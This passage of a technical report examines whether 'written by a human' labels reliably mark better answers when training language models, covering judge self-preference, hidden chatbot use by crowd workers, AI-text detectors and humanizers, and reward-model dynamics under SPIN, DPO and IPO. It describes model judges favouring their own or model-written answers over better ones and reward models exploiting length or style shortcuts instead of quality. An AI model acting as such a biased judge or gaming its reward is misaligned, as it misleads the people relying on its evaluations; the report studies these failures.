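| Films | 70% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.42 |

For products, an authorship label would usually agree with the human judges and disagree with the models. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, about six for each kind of item. The human texts were not careless work, since professionals often write product descriptions and academics put a lot of effort into abstracts, as Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in a reply to a critic.

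In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that critic, Yu (2025), argued that the models might not be recognising AI authorship at all. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same data, and its results fit that view. The five models that judged the texts had also written them, so Żatuchin could check whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. They favoured their own by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance, but all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has an interest in the answer, but the analysis uses public data. If the models share a taste, a panel of judges from different developers won't remove it.

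### Self-preference and real quality

A model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) therefore defines self-preference as rating one's own text higher when human annotators consider the texts equally good. It also found that models better at recognising their own writing showed more of this bias.

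Questions with checkable answers allow a cleaner test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own solutions with those of other models. On maths problems where exactly one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver they tested as a judge, was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own solution. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose that solution 86% of the time.

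Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its own solution is correct in 95 out of 100 such problems. If it picks all 95 of those and four of its five wrong ones, 96% of its choices of itself are right, but it rejects only one of its five wrong solutions. If it treated human answers the same way, a_H would be at most 0.14. Even if the human answer were better in 30% of all comparisons, this judge would choose that better answer in only about 4% of them all.

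Such mistakes need not come from a model favouring itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to see what is wrong with anyone else's bad solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of everyday requests, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better, and other models' inferior answers about 32%. Only the difference of about 7 points is self-preference. They also repeated four earlier experiments, and only about half of the reported cases of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction.

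A trainer needs to replace a confused judge with one that can solve the problem, and a self-preferring judge with a different model. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so style explains part of it. Hong found that leading models of late 2026 still preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's tests.

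### Four standards, from firmest to weakest

**Tests and machine-checked proofs** are the firmest standard because their results don't depend on anyone's taste. For each pair, they can show whether the answer ranked higher by authorship is correct and the other incorrect. But they measure only what they cover, and plenty of faulty code can pass two simple tests.

The comparison also has to be fair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small models, and measured the results on benchmarks. For all seven faults on which 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. But the best AI method came from roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per fault and couldn't revise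 them. If every attempt had an equal chance of being the best, an AI attempt would come first about 97% of the time. The result is good evidence for letting AI agents search, but it can't provide a value for q, which compares one human answer with one model answer.

Later outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a product's sales, can reveal faults that no reader noticed. In Si and colleagues' study, the research ideas had weaknesses that appeared only once someone tried them, and the scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated. Outcomes are weaker evidence than tests because they also depend on other things, such as the skill of whoever carries out the plan. At 100 hours per idea, no trainer could label a large dataset this way, but a few dozen outcomes can still show whether first impressions deserve any trust.

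**Expert judgment with measured agreement.** Experts can assess qualities that no test covers. If they disagree about which answer is better, either their labels are noisy or they want different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by asking judges about single qualities, such as clarity, as well as about the overall winner. Seven people who judged 21 difficult pairs agreed on the winner 58% of the time but on single qualities 93% of the time. They mostly saw the same differences but weighted them differently. A trainer who cares most about accuracy should therefore ask about accuracy separately.

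Agreement doesn't prove that judges are right, since they can share a bias, as the five models in the product experiment did. Agreement can also be lowest on the quality that matters most. Cao and colleagues also tested 21 model judges and excluded two whose judgments depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on individual qualities 86% of the time. Agreement on whether the final answer was correct was only 66%. Expert judgments can support or overturn an authorship label if the experts agree on the quality in question and have some record of judging it correctly.

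**Lay preference.** Ordinary readers can report which text they enjoyed or found easy to follow. That may be most of what makes an entertaining story good, although the general readers in Chakrabarty's experiment agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. For a question about programming or the dose of a medicine, their preference is little evidence of whether the human answer was worse. A model trained to imitate such readers should rank no higher than they do, unless its choices have been tested against a more reliable standard.

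### When a blinded win should change the estimate

A blinded win for the model is evidence only if judges choose the model's answer more often when it is better than when it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each win multiplies the odds that the model's answer was better by

$$\frac{a_M}{1-a_H}$$

With a_M at 0.9 and a_H at 0.6, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. If judges pick the model's answer 90% of the time even when the human one is better, a_H is 0.1 and the factor is 1, so even a thousand wins from such judges should not change the estimate of q.

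A trainer can estimate both probabilities by mixing in pairs where the better answer is already known, either from tests or because the trainer planted an error in the other answer. These pairs need to resemble the rest, because a judge who spots a broken program may still miss a wrong date. The correction is also unstable when judges are poor. If a_H and a_M add up to only 1.1, an error of 3 percentage points in the win rate shifts q by 0.3.

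So a trainer should lower q after a blinded win if the judges have passed such a check, the win survives reasonable controls for length and layout, and the writers, prompts and model match those in training. In a 2025 survey by Brooks and colleagues, 52 physicians mostly preferred GPT-4's answers to those of doctors on Reddit. That result should count more as evidence of good tone than of correct advice, since the survey measured the physicians' opinions, not patient outcomes.

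If the judges fail the check, the comparison leaves q unchanged. The judges' unreliability is not evidence that the human writers are good, so the trainer would still need a separate reason to trust the authorship label, such as the writers' record of correct answers. For the question about bread, the trainer could first check the chemistry in both answers, and ask readers to choose between them only if both are right.

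## Whether text labelled human was written by a person

A trainer who has had both answers about bread checked may still be wrong about who wrote them. If the baker pasted the question into a chatbot, another model wrote the answer labelled human. Some records are wrong from the start. SPIN's developers called ChatGPT dialogues human-annotated, and PARED used model-written demonstrations for "imitating humans". A trainer can discover such errors by reading how the dataset was made. It is much harder to discover that a paid writer used a chatbot for all or half of an answer without saying so.

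### Crowd workers with chatbots

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tried to measure how often workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used chatbots to write their answers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers a dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 study, so they already had summaries written before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier on those and on 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. In tests on summaries held back from training, it was right at least 97% of the time.

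The classifier marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written. When the researchers required a probability of at least 98%, it marked 15 (33%). With so few summaries, the true share could easily be as low as 20% or as high as 61%. However, keystroke records supported the classifier's results. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and it marked all five as human-written. Of the 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, it marked 10 as machine-written.

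In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, used a language model for the same task. They then gave the task to 720 more workers under different rules. The estimate was 28% for workers with no restrictions, and 16% for those who were asked directly not to use a model and shown the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it. When workers were asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 whose work showed near-certain signs of model use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

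### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer figures vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Nobody knows how many of those flags were correct, but the flagged answers differed from the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of all the other participants.

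Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of surveys on MTurk, the only platform with a worrying result. This figure may leave out people who do the survey themselves but paste in an answer or two from a chatbot.

Estimates for Prolific also seem to conflict. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of research participants reported using language models to help with open-ended questions. Yet *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) concludes that few submissions are AI-assisted, that these are highly concentrated, and that researchers routinely approve them. Both can be right, because the share of people who have used AI is different from the share of texts that AI wrote, which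 is the figure a trainer needs. If a third of participants use a chatbot for one answer in ten, only about 3% of the answers are machine-written.

Researchers sometimes keep answers in their datasets that they suspect a model wrote. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written, and six of the 44 had kept them without treating them differently. Many treated unusually quick work as a warning sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six, though the difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

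Some people who judge answers for AI companies use chatbots to do it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost the work for using chatbots, and one admitted to having used them. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts don't show how common the practice is, but they mean that a label recorded as a person's judgment can come from a model.

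Web text labelled human may also have been generated or edited by AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million pages dating from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for the detectors' estimated errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the previous two years. It was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, which include many small businesses and personal pages.

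Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) puts the share at only 10%, based on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Language can't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. A more likely reason is that Pew counted pages with significant signs of AI authorship and didn't correct for AI text its detector missed. Both samples include many old pages, so the share among new pages must be higher. A trainer can avoid most of the problem by using text archived before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

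### How well readers and detectors can tell

Readers with the right experience can tell human text from machine text quite well. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, 19 annotators judged about 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, and their accuracy averaged 87.6%. All were native speakers who worked with or studied language models. They usually saw a human text beside a machine one and only had to say which was which, whereas a trainer usually has only one text to judge.

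Accuracy also ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%. The annotators were at chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, and nearly perfect on Chinese answers to questions. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to ask for concrete details and less formulaic structure, average accuracy fell to 72.5%. A crowd worker trying to avoid detection could quickly write such a prompt.

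Software now does better on complete documents. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose models that were simply asked who had written a text. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one (0.01%). Gemini also flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of those may be machine-written.

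With such a detector, a trainer could remove most of the machine-written text from a dataset. If 30% of the texts labelled human are machine-written, removing 97% of those leaves 0.9 machine texts for every 70 human ones, a share of 1.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, far less than having experts read them.

However, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check OpenAI's contractors are not supposed to use detectors at all, because "they are not reliable". This may be partly because the text they check is short. The documents in Desai and colleagues' tests averaged 751 words, while Xu and Malkin's apparently human participants wrote a median of 12 words in reply to a typical open question. A comment explaining a rating may be no longer than that, which would leave a detector very little text to analyse.

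Detectors are also weak against deliberate evasion. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts and on versions rewritten by a Gemini model. They then ran the rewritten versions through a "humanizer", a program that alters machine-written text to get it past detectors. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged.

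| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals from 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Originals polished by AI | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

If every dishonest writer used the humanizer, a detector that caught 4% of their texts would reduce the machine-written share only from 30% to 29%. Most crowd workers probably don't use a humanizer, but those who know that a detector is in use have a reason to start.

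Desai and colleagues found that models can sometimes name the individual writer of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A trainer could use this method to confirm that a well-known author wrote a demonstration, but it also threatens the privacy of anonymous writers. The method is little use for checking an unknown contractor. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers of 91 stories when it didn't know their names.

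### Texts with two authors

Many texts have no single correct label. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every change made by the person or a model. They kept 362 texts, and people had written about a quarter of them alone. On average, a model had produced 51% of the tokens in a text, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times.

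Someone has to choose a threshold to turn such a record into a two-way label. A text with 40% machine tokens counts as human if the threshold is 50% and machine-written if it is 10%. With the threshold at 50%, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the "human" texts and Pangram 15.5%, while most of the freely available detectors flagged nearly all of them. These rates are over a thousand times the 0.01% in Desai and colleagues' test, probably in large part because a "human" text here could be nearly half machine-written and the researchers counted a verdict of "mixed" as "AI".

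Detectors sometimes give a verdict of "mixed" even to purely human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram seldom labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI raised Pangram's false-positive rate considerably. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts.

Texts most often gain a second author through editing. Karr and colleagues' detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that a person had written and a model had polished. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the label is for. Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the prose, the leading models identified the prose as AI-written only 77–81% of the time, and a specialised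 detector called ProseLens did so 48% of the time. But the benchmarks count any text that a model has edited as AI prose, including versions in which the model typically changed about 2% of the words.

Suppose one baker explains the chemistry of stale bread to a model and has it write the answer, while another asks the model for the chemistry and writes the answer in their own words. A trainer who trusts bakers to get the facts right should count the first answer as human, but a trainer who wants a model to sound more like a person should count the second, so no single label serves both. A log like the one Dycke and colleagues kept would let each trainer apply their own rule to the same text, but most existing datasets have no such log.

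### What contamination does to the label

Leave mixed texts aside and suppose that every text has one author. Let c be the share of "human" answers that a machine wrote, and let r be the probability that one of these is better than the answer from the model in training. As before, q is the probability that a real person's answer is better. A label that always favours the "human" answer is then right with probability

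$$q_{\text{label}} = (1-c)\,q + c\,r$$

The first term covers answers that people wrote, and the second covers the machine-written ones. Contamination changes the label's accuracy by c(r − q) compared with a dataset of purely human answers, so the label becomes more accurate whenever r is greater than q. The table shows the result when 30% of the "human" answers are machine-written.

| Real human answers | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
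|---|---|---|---|
| Usually worse than the model's (q = 0.4) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Usually better than the model's (q = 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

r depends on which chatbot the writers used. If the chatbot is about as good as the model in training, r will be near 0.5. If a company is training a small model and its contractors paste in answers from one of the best chatbots of 2026, r could well be 0.8. With q at 0.4, the label is then right 52% of the time. A trainer who tested the label would conclude that people write slightly better than the model, when they write worse.

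There is some evidence that secret help from a chatbot improves the work. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier marked as machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords from the abstract, while the others kept 31%. A keyword count is a crude measure of quality, but it agreed closely with people's ratings in the 2019 study.

A trainer who knows c and r can work backwards to the value for real people:

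$$q = \frac{q_{\text{label}} - c\,r}{1-c}$$

The same correction applies to blinded comparisons that take their human answers from the internet. In Brooks and colleagues' survey, doctors' replies on Reddit had a q of 0.21 against GPT-4. If a tenth of those replies had come from a chatbot as good as GPT-4, the replies doctors actually wrote would have had a q of 0.18. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the replies were recent enough that it could have.

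In the example with q at 0.4 and r at 0.8, removing every machine-written answer would lower the label's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.40. A trainer who only wants good answers might therefore keep them and correct the record of who wrote them, but one who wants the variety of human writing has a reason to remove them. In the Prolific study, the summaries marked as machine-written were more alike than the others, with similarity scores of 46% and 27%.

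## What authorship labels do to training as models improve

Suppose a trainer removes the machine-written answers from a dataset, leaving only demonstrations written by people. An authorship label can still be wrong about a response's quality, and it will be wrong more often as the model in training improves. A small example shows the effect on the model step by step.

Every answer in the example is poor, adequate or excellent, and scores 0, 1 or 2. People and the model produce the three grades with these probabilities:

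| | Poor (0) | Adequate (1) | Excellent (2) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

If the trainer pairs a random answer from the person with a random answer from the model, the person's answer is better in 16% of pairs, the model's is better in 48%, and the two are equal in 36%. If a tie counts as half, q is 0.34.

### Training the better writer to copy the worse one

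Under SPIN's update rule with λ = 1, one full round makes the model match the people exactly, so its average score falls from 1.4 to 1.0. A larger λ slows the fall. With λ = 2, the new probability of each grade is proportional to the square root of the product of the model's probability and the people's. That is √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.32, for excellent answers, 0.49 for adequate ones and 0.14 for poor ones. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.52 and 0.15, for an average score of about 1.18. The average falls to 1.09 after a second round and 1.04 after a third.

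A small λ can do more damage than copying. With λ = 0.5, the update overshoots. Only 6% of the model's answers are excellent, and its average drops to 0.77, well below the average of the people it learns from.

Real training runs stop short of the exact minimum in each round, so quality would fall less than this. The same rule would help a weaker model. If an earlier version gave poor answers half the time and excellent ones a tenth of the time, its average would be 0.6, and a round with λ = 1 would raise it to 1.0. Chen and colleagues tested SPIN in roughly that situation, with a small model learning from a stronger chatbot. The procedure stays the same when the model becomes better than its demonstrators, so a trainer who isn't measuring quality separately could easily miss the point at which training starts making the model worse.

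### The same answers scored by a discriminator

Suppose the trainer uses an ideal discriminator instead of SPIN, and that it can detect only the grade of an answer. By the earlier formula, its scores are:

| Grade | Discriminator's score | Score after a check that fails poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67 | 0 |
| Adequate | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Excellent | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 | 0.29 |

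The model gets the highest reward for its worst answers because people give poor answers twice as often as the model does. Damani and colleagues correct this error in VARL by multiplying the score by a correctness check. But adequate answers still receive about twice as much reward as excellent ones, since both pass the check.

The model will therefore give more adequate answers until they are three times as common as excellent ones, as they are among people's answers. The two scores are then equal. With no poor answers left, the model's average is 1.25, which is above the people's average but below the 1.4 it started with. Training on the check alone would remove the poor answers without favouring either of the other grades, and would raise the average to about 1.56. In this example, adding the discriminator lowers average quality by about 0.3 points, which a trainer might accept for the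 sake of variety.

### A reward gap that keeps growing

A reward model can also learn to recognise only whether a human or a model wrote an answer. It then gives every human answer one score and every model answer another. Let g be the human answer's score minus the model answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(g) is the predicted probability that the human answer is better.

With judged labels, judges choose the human answer in a share q of the pairs, assuming they judge correctly. The average loss is

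$$L_{\text{judged}}(g) = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

Its slope is σ(g) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) = q, which gives

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With authorship labels, the human answer is always the chosen one, so the loss is −log σ(g). Its slope, −σ(−g), is negative for every g, so increasing the gap g always lowers the loss, and there is no value at which training would stop.

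| q | Gap with judged labels | Gap with authorship labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | Grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 0 | Grows without limit |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | Grows without limit |

If a developer collects new judged labels for each generation of a model, the gap between the reward model's scores for human and model answers shrinks as the model improves, and changes sign once the model's answers are better. With authorship labels, the reward model learns to favor the human answer every time, and the gap grows with further training. The growth is slow, since each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3 points once the gap is large. But a gap of 4.6 already implies 99% confidence that the human answer is better, even where human answers win only three comparisons in ten.

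A real reward model scores answers from their text. A long answer almost never appears twice, so a large enough reward model can use some feature of the text to separate nearly every human answer in the training set from the model's. The gap would stay finite if people and the model often wrote identical answers.

DPO has the same weakness, because its loss has the same shape. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO may constrain the policy too little, so that it ends up always giving the same response. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the danger arises when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. Occasional disagreement among judges provides some protection, which is lost when a script always picks the human answer.

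Azar and colleagues proposed identity policy optimisation (IPO), which gives the gap a target. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The IPO loss, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lists it, is

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, and any gap above that raises the loss. With judged labels, the best average gap between human and model answers would be (2q − 1)/(2β), which is 3 at q = 0.8 and −2 at q = 0.3. With authorship labels it is 5 at every q. IPO therefore limits how far a wrong label can push the model, but the label still pushes it toward the worse answer.

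### Why more data doesn't remove the error

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If q is 0.3 and judges flip 20% of the labels at random, they will mark the human answer as better in 38% of pairs, and the gap will settle at −0.49 instead of −0.85. The reward model still scores the model's answers higher, and more pairs make the estimate more precise. When authorship decides the label, 70% of the labels are wrong at q = 0.3, all in favour of the human answer, and more pairs only reinforce the error.

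Nothing in the text of an answer predicts a random flip. Anything typical of human writing predicts an authorship label, so a reward model can learn length or style and ignore quality. To see how strong this effect can be, add length to the example. As in an earlier illustration, 70% of human answers and 10% of the model's are under fifty words, and length has nothing to do with grade. The best score a reward model can learn from authorship labels is the logarithm of how many times more common an answer is among people than in the model's output:

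| Grade | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.64 | −0.41 |
| Adequate | 2.35 | −0.69 |
| Excellent | 1.03 | −2.01 |

Every short answer outranks every long one, because the model gains about 3 points by writing a short answer instead of a long one, while answers of the same length but different grades differ by at most 1.6. This problem would occur even if the model weren't the better writer. With the weaker version, which gave poor answers half the time, the label would usually be right and the grades would be in the right order. But the reward model would still learn mainly to prefer brevity, because length would count for almost twice as much as the difference between poor and excellent.

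In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar describe this risk for reward models that treat demonstrations as good examples and a model's own answers as bad ones. Small differences, such as the choice of verbs or the response format, can dominate what the reward model learns. They propose taking both sets of answers from the same model, with those from before SFT as the bad examples and those from after it as the good ones, so that the two sets share most of their stylistic features. But this replaces one authorship label with another, and it works only if SFT made the model better. In the three-grade example, SFT on the human answers would lower the average from 1.4 to 1.0, so the new label would also favour the worse answers.

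A model can learn shortcuts from judges' labels too, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and confident wording among them. But those shortcuts have to match the judges' choices, whereas a model trained on authorship labels can use any habit that distinguishes human responses from model responses.

Trainers can limit how far a model exaggerates such habits. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a judge compares the model's response with a real person's and rates from 1 to 7 how much more likely the model's is to be the human one. The reward stops rising at 5, on the reasoning that a model is probably exploiting the judge if its response seems much more human than a real person's. Wiliński and colleagues saw a similar warning sign when PARED's discriminator rated the model's overlong answers above the demonstrations.

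### Whether human answers put a cap on the model

The common claim that human data "caps" a model's ability fairly describes where SPIN's training leads, but a model that learns only from people may still do better than they do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free online chess site, to predict the next characters in the written record of a game. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. The researchers gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

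The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player in their training data. They reached it only when the researchers lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

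Low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move plays the best move every time, because only 10% of players make each mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally represented in every position, copying the proportions can't beat the best player, because the result is the average of all the players, so any improvement has to come from removing the mistakes.

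Their measurements fit this account. Lowering the weakest model's temperature made its moves match Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but it rose by more than 5 points in some positions, and avoiding a few blunders can decide a game.

The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the stronger players' games were less varied, and they found less variety in the moves those players chose in common positions. If better players make fewer scattered mistakes and share more of their weaknesses, a vote can correct fewer of their errors. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

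A vote fails completely when most people make the same mistake. If most of the people who answer the question about bread believe that the fridge simply dries it out, a model at low temperature will give that explanation every time, even though a baker in the same dataset explained the starch correctly. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that non-experts often share misconceptions in this way. They describe two other routes by which a model can beat each of its sources:

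- **Selecting the right source.** If people write more about subjects they know, the correct answer can become the most common one on each subject. Bakers write more than lawyers do about bread, and lawyers write more about contracts.
- **Combining knowledge.** A model can put together facts from two people and answer a question that neither could answer alone.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with invented facts and simulated experts. In the voting experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 such experts still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Real people's mistakes are seldom that independent, so this figure is closer to a best case than to a realistic estimate.

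Voting doesn't help either when people's most common answer is only adequate, as in the three-grade example. Suppose each grade stands for one particular answer and the proportions are the same for every prompt. At low temperature, a model that has copied people will always give the adequate answer and score 1.0, while the original model would always give the excellent answer and score 2.0.

An authorship label can also undo the benefit of a vote. Suppose a trainer labels the players' moves as chosen and the chess model's low-temperature moves as rejected. In the position where 40% of players find the best move, 60% of the pairs rank a mistake above the best move. The other 40% pair the best move with itself, so no pair ranks it above a mistake. Training on these pairs pushes the model away from the best move, whereas plain imitation leaves it as the most probable one.

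### A limit on one stage of training

A limit on one stage of training need not apply to the finished model. Many developers start with imitation, then use judged labels or automatic tests. These later methods can help a model outperform its demonstrators, as a reward model did for WebGPT.

The earlier stage still matters, because later training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. Suppose the trainer samples four answers to each prompt and a perfect judge picks the best. The original model produces at least one excellent answer in 94% of these sets. After a round of SPIN with λ = 1 it does so in 59%, and after the round with λ = 0.5 that overshot, in only 21%. The trainer can make up the difference by drawing more samples, but that takes more computing time. If a stage makes excellent answers so rare that they never appear in the samples, further judging can't restore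 them.

The order of the stages therefore matters a great deal. At the start of training, a weak model can quickly learn from authorship labels what a good answer looks like, and later stages can correct much of the harm if the labels were wrong. If the labels are used at the end, no later stage can correct that harm before the model reaches users.

### When the human marking key is wrong

Tests of models have the same problem. An answer in the marking key usually counts as correct because an expert supplied it. This works well when the experts make fewer mistakes than the model.

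For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. An expert in the right field could typically solve one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, got 49 right. It initially seemed to have failed several more, but checks with the experts who had supplied those problems revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answers matched all the corrected ones. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so even these solutions were not always purely human work.

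Rechecking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it misses questions where both give the same wrong answer. This probably had little effect here, since the answers were numbers that were hard to guess.

Errors in a key matter more as models improve. Let k be the share of questions on which the key is wrong and m the share on which the model is wrong. Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the share of the model's apparent errors that are really errors in the key is

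$$\frac{k(1-m)}{k(1-m)+m(1-k)}$$

If the key's error rate k is 5%, the key is wrong in 5% of its disagreements with a model that gets half the questions wrong, 50% for a model that gets 5% wrong, and 84% for a model that gets 1% wrong. The key is therefore a good test of the first model but nearly useless for finding the third model's mistakes.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the last case on six existing physics tests. Physicists examined 308 apparent model failures and attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

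On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of the rise comes from dropping 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores are not for the same test. On four of the six tests, the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, where a wrong answer key is most likely. They could also see the model's answers, and a persuasive derivation might have swayed some of them. Even so, only 19 out of 308 were real errors, so these biases are unlikely to change the main finding.

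Ansari and colleagues warn that training on such keys can reinforce mistakes and penalise correct reasoning. The same applies when a judge uses a human answer as a reference. On an open-ended test, a model's score can also fall as the model improves, even if the key has no factual errors. Suppose a test gives the model a point whenever its answer has the same grade as a person's answer to the same prompt. In the three-grade example, a model that writes like people would score 44%, the better model 36%, and a model that always gives excellent answers 20%. A model that always gives adequate answers would score highest, at 60%.

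### Remedies and their costs

A trainer can have judges compare a sample of the pairs without knowing who wrote each answer, and use the results to estimate q, the share of pairs in which the human answer is better, for each kind of task. Suppose half the prompts come from a task where q is 0.9 and half from one where it is 0.3. Always choosing the human answer is right 60% of the time. Choosing the human answer on the first task and the model's on the second is right 80% of the time, and the trainer needs only enough judged pairs to learn which task favors the human answer and which favors the model's.

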